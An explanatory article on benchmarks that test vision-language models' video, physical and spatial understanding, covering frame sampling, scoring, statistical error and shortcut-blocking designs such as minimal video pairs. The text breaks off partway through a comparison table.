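# Video and spatial tests that vision-language models fail: how they are designed, what they measure and how long they last

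## What these tests are and how a model is shown a video

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini models and open models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Researchers compare them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks contain problems that most adults would fail, such as university-level questions about diagrams. A smaller group contains questions that nearly any adult, and sometimes a small child, can answer at a glance but that current models get wrong, such as where a rolling ball will end up, whether four photographs show the same room, or whether a car would fit between two parked ones.

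Answering questions about a video and generating one are different tasks that need different tests, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 physical set-ups, including a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They give a video generator the first three seconds, or a single frame, and compare where and when things move in the five seconds it produces with the real footage. In *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also track a falling object through the generated clip and calculate its acceleration, which should be 9.81 m/s². Text answers can't be measured this finely, which Upadhyay and colleagues consider a weakness of tests with two possible answers. But a question can cover things that comparing moving pixels can't settle, such as why a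 man stops running after a bus.

### Why designers look for easy tasks

Part of the reason is that these tests leave models room to improve. A test is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. A test that people pass and models fail is far from saturated, and the people's scores show that higher scores are possible. When both people and models do badly, the questions may be ambiguous or the answer key may be wrong. Those problems are much less likely if ordinary adults agree on the answers.

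Easy tasks also help identify which ability a model lacks. A model that fails a chemistry question about a diagram may have misread the diagram, or may not know the chemistry. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, therefore excludes questions that need calculation, academic knowledge or professional training. It also excludes questions that a sharp close-up of the right spot would settle, because those test eyesight. The remaining questions should test whether a model can infer what is not visible from what is. A model can still fail such a question because it was never shown the decisive moment.

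These tests also bear on the safety of robots and vehicles. Guo and colleagues argue that AI agents in homes, cars and workplaces need to see a scene roughly as the people around them do, and to notice, for example, a toddler edging toward the stairs before anything has happened. AI companies' own documentation gives this concern some support. OpenAI lists precise spatial localization among its models' weaknesses, with chess positions as the example, and Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, describes the coordinates that Claude returns as approximate. But a benchmark score is limited evidence of how a vehicle will perform on the road. The vehicle may run on a different model, with other sensors and a much faster stream of images, and a score on a few hundred clips does not measure how often a mistake would cause harm. A bad score is still a good reason to examine the machine more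 closely.

### From video to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, so images must be converted into tokens too. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with three parts. A neural network called the vision encoder turns small patches of the image into lists of numbers. A second, much smaller network, the merger, compresses the lists from each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token in the format the language model uses. The language model then processes the visual and text tokens together and writes the answer.

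For video, software first picks out still frames, which then go through the encoder. Anything that happened between two chosen frames is missing from the input. In Qwen3-VL, a written timestamp such as "3.0 seconds" precedes each group of frames. The OpenMOSS Team's *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes putting one before every frame, because the team's training software takes from 1 to 16 frames per second depending on how much is moving. Without timestamps, a model would have the order of the frames but no direct record of the time between them.

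So much of a video is left out because each frame uses many tokens. Anthropic counts one token for every patch of 28 by 28 pixels. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and, for GPT-6 Astra, multiplies their number by 1.2. A frame of 768 by 432 pixels therefore comes to 448 tokens for Claude and 404 for GPT-6 Astra. Google counts a flat 66 tokens per frame at Gemini's default low resolution for video, or 258 at higher resolution. An ordinary camera records about 30 frames per second, so sending Claude every frame of a one-minute video of this size would take about 806,000 tokens. That is most of a one-million-token context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once. Anthropic's limit on the number of images would block the request long before it reached that size.

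### A ball falls off a table

Consider a ball that rolls off a table 0.75 m high. Leaving air resistance aside, the fall lasts

t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 0.75 / 9.81) ≈ 0.39 seconds.

By default, Gemini samples video at one frame per second. If the drop is equally likely to begin at any point between two frames, the chance that a frame catches the ball in the air is 39%. In the other 61% of cases, the model receives frames of the ball only on the table and then on the floor. Google cautions that fast action may lose detail at this rate. At two frames per second the chance rises to 78%, but at most one frame shows the fall. Estimating the ball's speed takes two frames, and seeing that it is accelerating takes three. Guaranteeing three frames of the fall would require sampling at about 7.7 frames per second. The camera recorded eleven or twelve frames of the fall, and a person watching the clip is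 shown all of them.

Whether missing frames matter depends on the question. A model can answer "Did the ball fall?" from the frames before and after the fall, but answering "Did it touch the chair on the way down?" may require a frame that the model never received. In that case better reasoning won't help, yet the wrong answer looks just like a failure to understand falling. A designer can avoid the problem by choosing slow events, using still photographs, or raising the sampling rate where the model's provider allows it.

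### Different models get different frames

A model's frame budget is the number of still frames it receives from a video, and the limit varies by provider. OpenAI accepts up to 1,500 images in one request. Anthropic accepts 600, or 100 for models with a context window of 200,000 tokens, and uses only the first frame of an animated image. For both, testers must first cut the video into stills. Google accepts a video file up to one hour long at high resolution, or three hours at low, and samples the frames itself. Developers can choose another frame rate or switch on an "agentic" mode, in which a recent Gemini model moves back and forth through the clip and loads selected parts at a frame rate that suits the question. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Google says one use of this mode is finding split-second changes that sampling at one frame per second misses.

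Guo and colleagues publish their frame handling in unusual detail. Models that accept video files get the file. For the rest, software takes two frames per second until it hits a cap of N frames, and for longer clips it spreads the N frames evenly, so that a clip of T seconds gets the smaller of 2 and N/T frames per second. Their cap is 500 unless a provider's limit is lower. Their longest clip runs for 28 minutes, and the caps have the following effect on it:

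| Model | Cap on frames | Longest clip at the full 2 frames per second | Gap between frames in a 28-minute clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 500 | 250 s | 3.4 s |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 250 | 125 s | 6.7 s |
| Kimi K3 | 100 | 50 s | 17 s |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 60 | 30 s | 28 s |

At some point in that clip the ball drops off the table. With 500 frames, the chance that at least one shows the ball in the air is about 12%, and with 60 frames it is 1.4%. Most of their clips are far shorter, with a median of 76 seconds, but even at that length GPT-6 Astra gets only 152 frames and GLM-5.3-flash gets 60. Guo and colleagues varied the frame budget and confirmed that it affects scores.

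Other benchmarks supply frames differently. *VideoNet* (2026), a test of recognizing specialized actions, allows at most 56 frames for GPT-5, 256 for GPT-5.4 and 48 for the open model InternVL3.5. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a video-editing benchmark, gives 32 frames to InternVL3.5 and, for videos longer than 80 seconds, combines GPT-5's frames into two-by-two grids. The actual frame rate can also differ from the stated one. *NEST* (2026), a benchmark built on whole films, requests one frame per second for Qwen3-VL, but the model's preprocessing software keeps only 768 frames of the film. For the average film in the set, that is about 0.13 frames per second, or one frame every seven or eight seconds.

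So a table of scores ranks each model together with the software that prepares its input. It is hard to see a fair way around this. Limiting every model to the smallest amount of input any of them accepts would handicap those that can take more. Giving each model its maximum would make scores depend partly on how much input its provider allows, though this is closer to what a user would get.

In all these procedures, the model gets the frames of a finished clip and then the question. The OpenMOSS Team calls this offline understanding and distinguishes it from real-time understanding, where a model watches a scene as it happens, decides when to speak, and keeps watching while it speaks. A household robot would need real-time understanding.

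### Items, answers and scores

An item is one benchmark question, together with its image or video and its correct answer. In a multiple-choice item, the model picks from a list of options, and a simple program can mark its choice. But a model can often find the correct answer by ruling out unlikely options. This is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without using the ability being tested.

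A model can also gain points on a multiple-choice test by guessing, so its score should be compared with the chance level, which is the score expected from random guessing. The chance level is one half with two options, one third with three and a quarter with four. If a model can solve some questions and guesses at random on the rest, a score s on a test with chance level c implies that it can solve a share (s − c)/(1 − c) of the questions. A score of 60% then means that it can solve about 47% of the questions when there are four options, but only 20% when there are two.

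Guo and colleagues ask for free answers instead, which brings the chance level close to zero for most questions, though a model can still guess "left or right?" correctly half the time. These answers are harder to mark. Another language model acts as judge, comparing each answer with a reference answer and a list of required points that people wrote, and the item counts as solved only if the answer includes every point. The judge does not get the video, so it cannot substitute its own reading of the scene for the human one.

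The usual score is pass@1, the share of items that a model answers correctly in a single attempt. A model's answer to the same question can change from one run to the next, so testers often run the whole set several times and average the results. Guo and colleagues run each item three times.

The models' scores normally appear beside a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. This score depends on who the people are and how they take the test. The baseline for *Humanity's Sixth Sense* came from twenty paid annotators, who are not a random sample of adults, and a person who can replay a clip has an easier task than one who sees it once. Giving people and models the same conditions is also hard. The annotators answered in free text, as the models did, but they watched moving video, while most of the models got a set of stills.

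### How far off a score can be

Many of these benchmarks are small, because good items are expensive to make, and on a small test luck plays a large part. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the designer might have asked. For a share p of correct answers on n items, each right or wrong, the standard error is then

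SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model gets 60 of 100 items right, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 50% to 70%. If each item has two options, the lower end is barely above the chance level of 50%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

If a second model scores 68% on the same items, the eight-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points either way when the two results are treated separately. Miller recommends comparing the models item by item, which removes the noise from some items being hard for both. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to about nine points, which is still larger than the difference.

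Three attempts at each of 100 items give a less precise score than one attempt at each of 300. Extra attempts average out the randomness in the model's answers, but they don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of items. In an example of Miller's, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, even unlimited attempts remove only two thirds of the variance. Asking several questions about one video also makes the score less precise than the number of questions suggests, because a model that misreads the video tends to get them all wrong. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the figure from a calculation that treats the questions as independent.

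The formula also assumes that the items were drawn at random. If a designer tries candidate items on a model and keeps the ones it gets wrong, those items are not a random sample of anything, and a small standard error does not correct for that.

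## Predicting collisions in simulated video: CLEVRER, Physion and later retests

Simulated video comes close to the random draw that Miller's formula assumes. Once a designer has set the rules for making a scene, software can produce any number of scenes, each with an exact record of which objects touched and when. Two benchmarks of this type, CLEVRER and Physion, set the pattern for later tests, which play the start of an event, stop the video and ask how it ends. Both predate today's vision-language models, and the evidence that people find them easy is weaker than one might expect.

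### Colliding blocks on a tabletop

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) uses a physics engine, software that calculates motion from the laws of mechanics, to simulate cubes, spheres and cylinders moving across a flat tabletop. The program starts with one moving object, adds a second on a course to hit it, and keeps adding objects this way. No two objects in a video share the same shape, material and color, so "the gray metal cube" refers to only one object. Each simulation runs for seven seconds, but the video shows only the first five. The last two are used to determine the answers to questions about what happens next.

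The 20,000 videos come with about 305,000 machine-written questions of four types:

- Descriptive questions ask what the video shows, such as how many metal objects are moving when it ends.
- Explanatory questions ask which earlier events were responsible for a collision.
- Predictive questions offer two events and ask which will happen after the video stops.
- Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened without one of the objects. Taking away a cube can prevent one collision and allow another that the video never showed.

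Descriptive questions have one-word answers. The other types offer up to four options, and any number of them may be correct. A model can therefore get a score per option, where guessing gets 50%, or a stricter score per question, which requires the model to judge every option correctly. Yi and colleagues found that random answers scored 25.5% per question on predictive questions and 10.3% on counterfactual ones.

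The original CLEVRER scores are now dated. Yi and colleagues trained their models on CLEVRER's training videos. A network called MAC, which also received the outline and attributes of every object, answered 86.4% of the descriptive questions but only 42.9% of the predictive and 25.1% of the counterfactual ones. The team's own system answered 68.7% of the predictive questions and 42.2% of the counterfactual ones. It turned the video into a record of objects and positions, used a separate network to extrapolate their motion, and ran each question as a small program on the result.

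Yi and colleagues give no human score. Most adults could surely say which blocks collided, but it is less certain that they could work out a chain of three collisions with one block missing. The survey *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) counts the plain scenes as a strength, because trouble picking out the objects is less likely to distort the reasoning results.

### Will red touch yellow?

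*Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tests whether viewers can predict if the red object will touch the yellow one before everything comes to rest. Its scenes vary much more than CLEVRER's, with eight scenarios that include rows of dominoes, unstable stacks, rolling objects and falling cloth. Participants looked at the first frame for two seconds while the two objects flashed red and yellow, watched 1.5 seconds of video, and then chose yes or no. The two objects touch in half of the 150 videos in each scenario.

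Bear and colleagues recruited 800 people and kept the data of 688, who answered correctly 71% of the time. Corrected for guessing, that is equivalent to solving 42% of the items, so Physion is not easy for people. On some videos, participants did significantly worse than chance. Many of these videos showed an object on the brink of falling, and the less likely outcome then occurred. A model's correct answer on such an item, where people fail, is not necessarily evidence of better understanding.

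The models tested here are also outdated. None could read a question, so the researchers fitted a small yes-or-no classifier to each one's internal features. Networks that received the exact position and shape of every object from the simulator came close to human accuracy, and one matched it. Networks that worked from the images fell far short. Bear and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was extracting the physical state of the scene from the pixels. The classifier did no better with the image-based networks' forecasts of the coming frames than with the observed frames alone.

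*Physion++* (Tung, Ding and colleagues, 2023) made the outcome depend on properties that a still image can't show: mass, friction, elasticity and deformability. In many of the videos, an object first takes part in a collision that reveals a property such as its mass. A curtain then hides the scene while the objects move to new places, and a second event begins. The videos come in matched pairs in which the second event starts from the same arrangement, but the hidden property differs and so does the outcome. These pairs are an early version of the minimal pair, two nearly identical videos with opposite answers, which later benchmarks use to block shortcuts.

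People scored only 60% on Physion++, equivalent to solving 20% of the items and guessing on the rest. Most of the video models scored slightly above chance, and cutting the part of the video that revealed the hidden property barely changed their scores. Tung and colleagues also tested a "fully observed" version, in which the video continues until the red object hits or misses the yellow one, so no prediction is needed. The best image-based network still scored only 65%, so much of its difficulty was in detecting the contact.

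### The 2025 retest

All of those networks needed training on the benchmark. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Does Physics Knowledge Emerge in Frontier Models?*, tested six general-purpose vision-language models on its questions without that training. Two were OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1. The other four were open models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, which was small even then, so the title uses "frontier" loosely.

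The new element was a set of five true-or-false diagnostic subtests for each Physion and Physion++ video. Three concern perception: is there a red object, is there a yellow object, and does the wall in between have a hole? Two concern physics: will the red cone move left if the video continues, and did the hole prevent the cone from reaching the mat? If a model fails the benchmark question, the subtests should indicate whether it missed an object or misjudged a motion.

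The table gives the accuracy on 2,390 videos cut before the outcome. The other columns cover the 2,110 videos with all five subtests.

| Model | Correct on cut videos | Passed all 3 perception subtests | Accuracy after passing / failing them | Passed both physics subtests | Accuracy after passing / failing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.7% | 47% | 56.0 / 54.4% | 40% | 56.3 / 54.4% |
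| o1 | 51.8% | 46% | 54.1 / 50.8% | 33% | 60.1 / 48.6% |
| VideoLLaVA-7B | 51.0% | 28% | 49.7 / 52.2% | 25% | 58.0 / 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.3% | 36% | 52.9 / 49.5% | 26% | 48.0 / 51.7% |
| InternVL-4B | 49.1% | 25% | 46.9 / 49.2% | 25% | 47.8 / 48.9% |
| VideoLLaVA-NeXT-7B | 36.1% | 11% | 39.0 / 36.5% | 13% | 38.4 / 36.5% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 12.5% | | 25% | |

Passing the subtests made little difference for most models. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet infer that perception and physical reasoning remain separate skills in these models, rather than combining into causal understanding.

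Guessing explains the weak link between the subtests and the benchmark score at least as well. Only GPT-4o scored clearly above 50%. Corrected for guessing, it solved about 9% of the items, and roughly 1,080 of its 1,307 correct answers were luck. Whether a guess is right doesn't depend on whether the model recognized the cone. Near chance level, every subtest will therefore show a weak link with the benchmark score, even if the two skills would be closely connected in a model that could do the task. Guessing also affects the physics subtests. Three of the open models passed both of them about as often as coin flips would, so their passes may reflect little more than two lucky guesses.

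Bagdonaviciute and Vineet also argue that most correct answers came with only three or four of the five subtests passed. GPT-4o passed all five in 20.6% of the cases it answered correctly. This would suggest right answers for the wrong reasons if GPT-4o passed all five just as often when it answered incorrectly, but they give the breakdown only for correct answers.

Two models are exceptions to the flat pattern. On videos where they passed both physics subtests, o1 did 11.5 points better, a difference of about five standard errors, and VideoLLaVA-7B did 8.8 points better. o1's difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11, which is weak but unlikely to be noise. It may still not reflect an understanding of physics, because a model that tends to answer "true" would produce such a link wherever the correct answers to the subtest and the benchmark question tend to agree.

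The fully observed condition is more telling, because the models stayed close to guessing even though the video showed the outcome. A model that can't report a collision it has been shown is failing at a step before prediction. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet don't state how many frames the models were given, so the contact may also have fallen between two sampled frames.

Their CLEVRER results come from 100 videos and are weak evidence. o1 answered the counterfactual question correctly every time for 21 videos, sometimes for 42 and never for 37. Its accuracy on the predictive questions was 57%, 81% and 62% in these three groups. The standard error for the group of 21 is about 11 points, so chance could explain why accuracy rises and then falls.

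### Controls on real video

Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with real footage in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*. Their benchmark, EscherVerse, has 8,000 questions about clips from online videos. The questions cover hidden objects, changes of viewpoint, predictions and the aims behind people's movements. Eleven trained annotators averaged 90.6%, while the best of 27 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 57.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the runner-up, GPT-5, both date from 2025.

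For 200 of the questions, the researchers added a control question about a visual fact needed for the answer. For instance, a model must at least recognize a golf ball to say where it ended up relative to a player. The fact was visible in the same 16 frames that the model received for the main question. Six of seven models answered 70.5% to 86.0% of the control questions correctly, 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points more than on the main questions. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, answered 40.5% of the control questions and 38.0% of the main questions correctly.

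Each gap is also the minimum share of pairs in which the model got the control right and the question wrong. For example, a model that gets 80% of the controls and 40% of the questions right must have done this in at least 40% of pairs. So in at least a third to a half of the pairs, depending on the model, it identified the required fact and still got the question wrong.

This doesn't prove that reasoning was at fault. Each control covers one necessary fact, but a question may depend on several. For example, a model can recognize the ball and still lose track of it in the ninth frame. The 16 frames also favor the controls, because the researchers wrote the controls to be answerable from them, while the main question may depend on a moment between two frames.

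Gu and colleagues also had two raters classify 300 errors from three models, without knowing which model had produced which answer. A third rater settled disagreements. After weighting, they attributed 12.1% of the errors to perception and 14.2% to physical prediction. The largest group, at 28.8%, was "spatiotemporal grounding", roughly a failure to track what was where and when. Another 23.7% involved the wrong point of view, and in 9.6% the raters blamed an ambiguous question. If spatiotemporal grounding is counted as perception, perception's share rises from 12% to 41%. Guo and colleagues use their own labels for the errors in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which makes errors even harder to compare across benchmarks.

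### Do the two studies conflict?

Bagdonaviciute and Vineet looked at individual videos and found that models did hardly any better on those where they had passed the perception subtests. Gu and colleagues found that models can often identify a necessary fact and then go wrong on the question that depends on it. The two findings are compatible because Gu and colleagues compared averages, one for the controls and one for the questions that depend on them. A gap of 40 points between two averages can occur whether the individual answers are strongly linked or almost unrelated.

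The studies do agree where they overlap. In the retest, too, the models generally did better on perception than on physics. But neither study shows that the models are especially weak at prediction. Gu and colleagues compared 50 pairs of questions about the same clips, including 16 that paired a tracking question with a prediction question. Three models' scores on the two halves of the pairs differed by only 4 to 8 points, too little to distinguish from chance with so few clips.

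A more direct test is to supply the perception from outside the model. *PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which specialized software reconstructs the objects in a video and their 3D paths, then estimates friction and relative masses. Google's Gemini 3 Flash can run the resulting simulation forward, or delete an object and run it again, before it answers. In one experiment on 100 CLEVRER scenes, the model received the reconstructed paths but could not run the simulation. It correctly answered 61.4% of the predictive questions and 16.2% of the counterfactual ones. With the simulation, it correctly answered 60.0% and 71.9%.

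The same model had scored 42.7% and 16.6% when working from video alone on a set of 1,000 scenes. The scenes aren't the same, so small differences mean nothing, but the overall pattern is clear. Better tracking seems to have helped a good deal with predicting what comes next, where the model can often extend a motion already under way. It didn't help with working out what would have happened without the cube, because that required calculating events that never occurred, which Gemini 3 Flash couldn't do from the paths alone.

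### Scores from 2026

Yang and colleagues appear to have published the newest scores for general-purpose models on any of these sets, in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra and its rivals of late 2026 seem to have no published scores on the simulated sets or on EscherVerse. Gu and colleagues used a GPT-6 model, but only to sort questions into types. The CLEVRER figures below are per question.

| | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
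|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 7.2% | 25.4% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash without the video | 27.0% | 24.7% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 36.8% | 35.6% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.9% | 61.8% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.2% | 85.7% | 51.3% |
| PhysMind | 77.0% | 67.0% | 70.6% |

Models no longer score near chance on CLEVRER, as they did in the retest. GPT-5.5 did well with only eight still frames, while the Gemini models received the whole clip. The second row is a blind control, where the model gets the question without the video. It shows that a model can infer part of the answer to explanatory questions from the wording alone, but almost nothing about the answers to the other two types.

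GPT-5.5 answered correctly on 58.1% of 384 Physion++ clips, close to the 60% that Tung and colleagues measured for people, though those clips came from only five of the nine scenarios. Yang and colleagues also scored the clips in matched pairs, and GPT-5.5 got both right in 22.4% of pairs. That is slightly less than the 25% expected from coin flips and looks like complete failure.

GPT-5.5 seems to have picked up some evidence of mass, friction or bounciness, but only in a minority of cases. Of the 192 pairs, it got both clips right in 43, one right in 137 and neither in 12. The two clips in a pair have opposite outcomes, so in the 137 pairs where it got one right, it gave the same answer for both and failed to tell them apart. In the 55 pairs where it gave different answers, it got both right 43 times, compared with about 27 expected from guessing.

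CLEVRER scores also depend on whether a model has trained on CLEVRER. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) fine-tuned a model with only 3 billion parameters on CLEVRER's training questions, and several versions reached 85% to 91% per option. GPT-5.5 got 83.7% per option on Yang and colleagues' somewhat different selection. The training videos and questions have been public for years, and outsiders can't check whether a company has trained a model on them.

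Such gains need not come from the video. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026), researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters by rewarding correct answers. On 105 CLEVRER counterfactual questions, its score rose from 37.1% to 41.9% with the video, and from 17.1% to 27.6% without it.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy therefore tested whether their trained models' answers depended on the objects the models cited as evidence. Across five models, blacking out the cited regions overturned 9.7% of the correct CLEVRER answers, while blacking out regions of the same size elsewhere in the same frames overturned 4.5%. The cited objects did matter, but about nine in ten correct answers did not change when those regions were hidden, partly because an object hidden in one frame remains visible in others.

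## Videos chosen to block shortcuts: MVPBench, IntPhys 2, CausalVQA and fail videos

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy hid parts of frames after training to test whether a model relied on them. A designer can also act earlier by choosing videos and questions that make it hard to answer without watching.

Suppose a question asks "What will the person do with the knife?" and one option is that the person will cut a tomato. A model can pick that option without the video, because that is what people mostly do with knives and tomatoes. More neutral wording won't help if the last frame shows a knife above a tomato, because the model can then answer from that frame alone and the question no longer tests whether it followed what happened.

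Such shortcuts are common. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks by giving models more of each item in steps. It counts a benchmark as broken at the first step where a model scores within five percentage points of Gemini 3.5 Flash's score with the video, normally from 32 frames.

| What the model gets, in addition to the rows above | Benchmarks that break here |
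|---|---|
| The answer options | 17 |
| The question | 13 |
| Other items from the same benchmark | 5 |
| One frame, or captions of the frames | 27 |
| The frames in random order, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| (Never breaks) | 38 |

So 35 benchmarks break without the model seeing any frames. On the 51 benchmarks that reached the shuffling test and have complete results for it, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy with the frames in random order. Not every broken benchmark has a shortcut, though. If a benchmark is so hard that Gemini scores near chance, a model that guesses will also score within five points of it. Song and colleagues saw this especially among the benchmarks that break when the model sees only the answer options.

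Of the benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026, 34% fail before the model receives any visual input, compared with 19% of earlier ones. Song and colleagues suspect this is because language models now write or polish many of the questions and options, and the wording can give the answer away. *Video-Oasis* (Lim, Shim and colleagues, 2026) counted items instead of benchmarks and found a similar problem, with models able to solve more than half of the items without the images or without the temporal context.

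### One question, two videos, opposite answers

The most direct way to block shortcuts is to use minimal pairs, which Physion++ did in an early form. *Vinoground* (2024) took a related approach with 1,000 short videos and captions. GPT-4o scored about 50% on it, and people scored about 90%.

Krojer, Komeili and colleagues (2025) applied the idea on a much larger scale in *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*. Their benchmark, MVPBench, has about 55,000 questions in 27,500 pairs. The videos come from nine existing datasets, including CLEVRER and Vinoground, and show people handling objects, robots moving things around, and simulated tests of intuitive physics.

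A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos. There are two possible answers, so a model that guesses separately for each video gets both right with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. A model that ignores the video scores zero, because it gets the same text both times, gives the same answer, and is right for only one video. A bias that would raise an ordinary score therefore lowers this one toward zero.

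The best open model scored 40.2% in 2025, and people scored 92.9%. After correction for guessing, the model solved about 20% of the pairs and people about 91%. Pair scoring makes a weak model look weaker than the usual scoring of single videos would. A model that is right on 63% of single videos, with independent errors, gets only about 40% of the pairs right. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), an overview of the field, gives 40.2% as the overall state of the art, but Krojer and colleagues claim it only for open models.

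Pairs like these don't block every shortcut, because two videos can look alike overall and still differ in a frame that gives away the answer. If a cup ends up on the left in one clip and on the right in the other, the last frame is enough to answer "Which way did the hand push it?" *TimeBlind* (2026) is stricter because its paired videos have the same static content and differ only in how events unfold over time. Each of its 600 pairs also has complementary questions, making four answers per pair. If all four must be right, coin flips would score about 6%. The best of more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 48.2%, while people scored 98.2%.

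### Possible and impossible events

Psychologists use a method called violation of expectation to study what babies expect before they can talk. They show a baby an event that obeys physics and one that doesn't, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and measure how long the baby looks at each. A longer look at the impossible event suggests that the baby expected something else.

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, adapted it for AI models. They used a video game engine to make 1,416 realistic-looking videos of about ten seconds each. The impossible ones break one of four principles:

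- Permanence: objects continue to exist when they are out of sight.
- Immutability: objects keep their shape and structure.
- Continuity: objects move smoothly through space and time, without jumping.
- Solidity: objects take up space and can't pass through one another.

In every scene, something hides the object or the camera turns away and back, so the viewer has to remember what was there.

The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, and two of the videos have a brick in the way. With or without the brick, the ball changes course in one video and rolls straight on in the other. Changing course is possible only when the brick is there, and rolling straight on is possible only when it isn't, so a model can't tell whether a video is possible from the brick alone or the motion alone.

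People scored 92.4% on the 344 held-out videos, whose answers are private. The best vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 56.1%, while guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta that predicts what comes next and doesn't use language, scored 56.4%. Because there are so few videos, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's score is wide, from about 51% to 61%.

People and models were tested differently. Three people rated each video on a four-point scale, and Bordes and colleagues counted the majority verdict. The raters had first watched ten physically normal videos to get used to the simulator. The models judged one video at a time, without those examples. A majority is usually more accurate than a single person. If each rater is right 83% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time. Real raters tend to misjudge the same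 videos, so a typical individual would probably score between 83% and 92%.

The models had an advantage of their own on the 1,012 videos of the main set, where people scored 96.4%, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and published the best run. Guessing at random on the whole set twelve times would give a best score of about 52.6%, on average. Two of the four vision-language models scored 52.3%, and GPT-4o scored 53.8%. The held-out results are more trustworthy because each model was run only once.

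Some of the failures may have little to do with physics. Most models did worse when given more frames, and their answers depended on the wording of the prompt. The models were also sensitive to differences between three versions of the same scene that looked identical to people except for details such as drifting clouds.

### Real footage and five kinds of question

A simulator lets the designer control every object, but its videos are less realistic. *CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 779 real clips that people filmed from their own point of view while playing basketball, climbing, cooking or repairing a bike. The benchmark has 793 questions, each in two versions with five options. The table shows how often a single answer was correct.

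| Question type | What it asks | Questions | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What the clip shows | 288 | 90.6% | 84.2% |
| Anticipation | What will probably happen next | 208 | 83.5% | 57.2% |
| Planning | Which steps lead to a goal, or why someone does something | 141 | 84.0% | 75.9% |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened if something had been different | 89 | 76.6% | 61.8% |
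| Hypothetical | What else could happen in this situation | 67 | 75.9% | 66.4% |
| All | | 793 | 84.8% | 71.6% |

Gemini came within about six points of people when describing a clip but fell 26 points short when predicting what came next. Many of the prediction questions are about a person's next move, so the gap isn't purely about physics. Gemini was also given only ten frames per clip, with its "thinking" feature off. The human scores are higher partly because Foss and colleagues removed the 14% of items for which the answer most people chose didn't match the answer key.

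CausalVQA has two versions of each question. The correct answer is the same in both, but the wrong options are paraphrased and the options are in a different order. To block language shortcuts, the benchmark leaves out every question that a text-only model, Llama 3.1 70B, got right in both versions without the clips. This removed about 39% of the questions. A model gets full credit only if it answers both versions correctly, and Gemini scored 61.7% on this measure.

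This is a weaker safeguard than MVPBench's pairs because the video and the correct answer stay the same, so a model with a blind preference for one option can choose it both times without penalty. Guessing independently among five options is right both times in 1/5 × 1/5 = 4% of cases, but repeating one guess is right both times in 20%.

That makes the blind control hard to interpret. A different text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 25.1% on the finished benchmark without the clips. This is six times the expected score for independent guessing, but only slightly above that for consistent guessing. Foss and colleagues acknowledge that some hints remain in the text. One reason may be that human reviewers edited the questions after the Llama filter was applied, and nobody ran it again.

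People who saw only the last frame of each clip still chose the right answer 71.8% of the time, about the same as Gemini with ten frames. But the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the two-version measure fell from 49.1% to 21.7% when it got only the last frame. A better model might well use the single-frame shortcut as people do, and its score would then rise even if it got no better at following events over time.

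Another approach is to grade the reasoning along with the answer. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) has over 3,000 questions about images and videos. For each question, experts mapped how the objects, properties and events depend on one another in a causal graph. The researchers compare a model's written reasoning with this graph. A lucky guess should then score badly, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

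### How to read Meta's leaderboard

FAIR, a research lab at Meta, released MVPBench, IntPhys 2 and CausalVQA in June 2025, and its *Leaderboard* lists models' results on them side by side. The columns follow different rules, so they aren't directly comparable. The model scores below are the original ones from the papers.

| | A point requires | Guessing | People | Best first model score | Private answers |
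|---|---|---|---|---|---|
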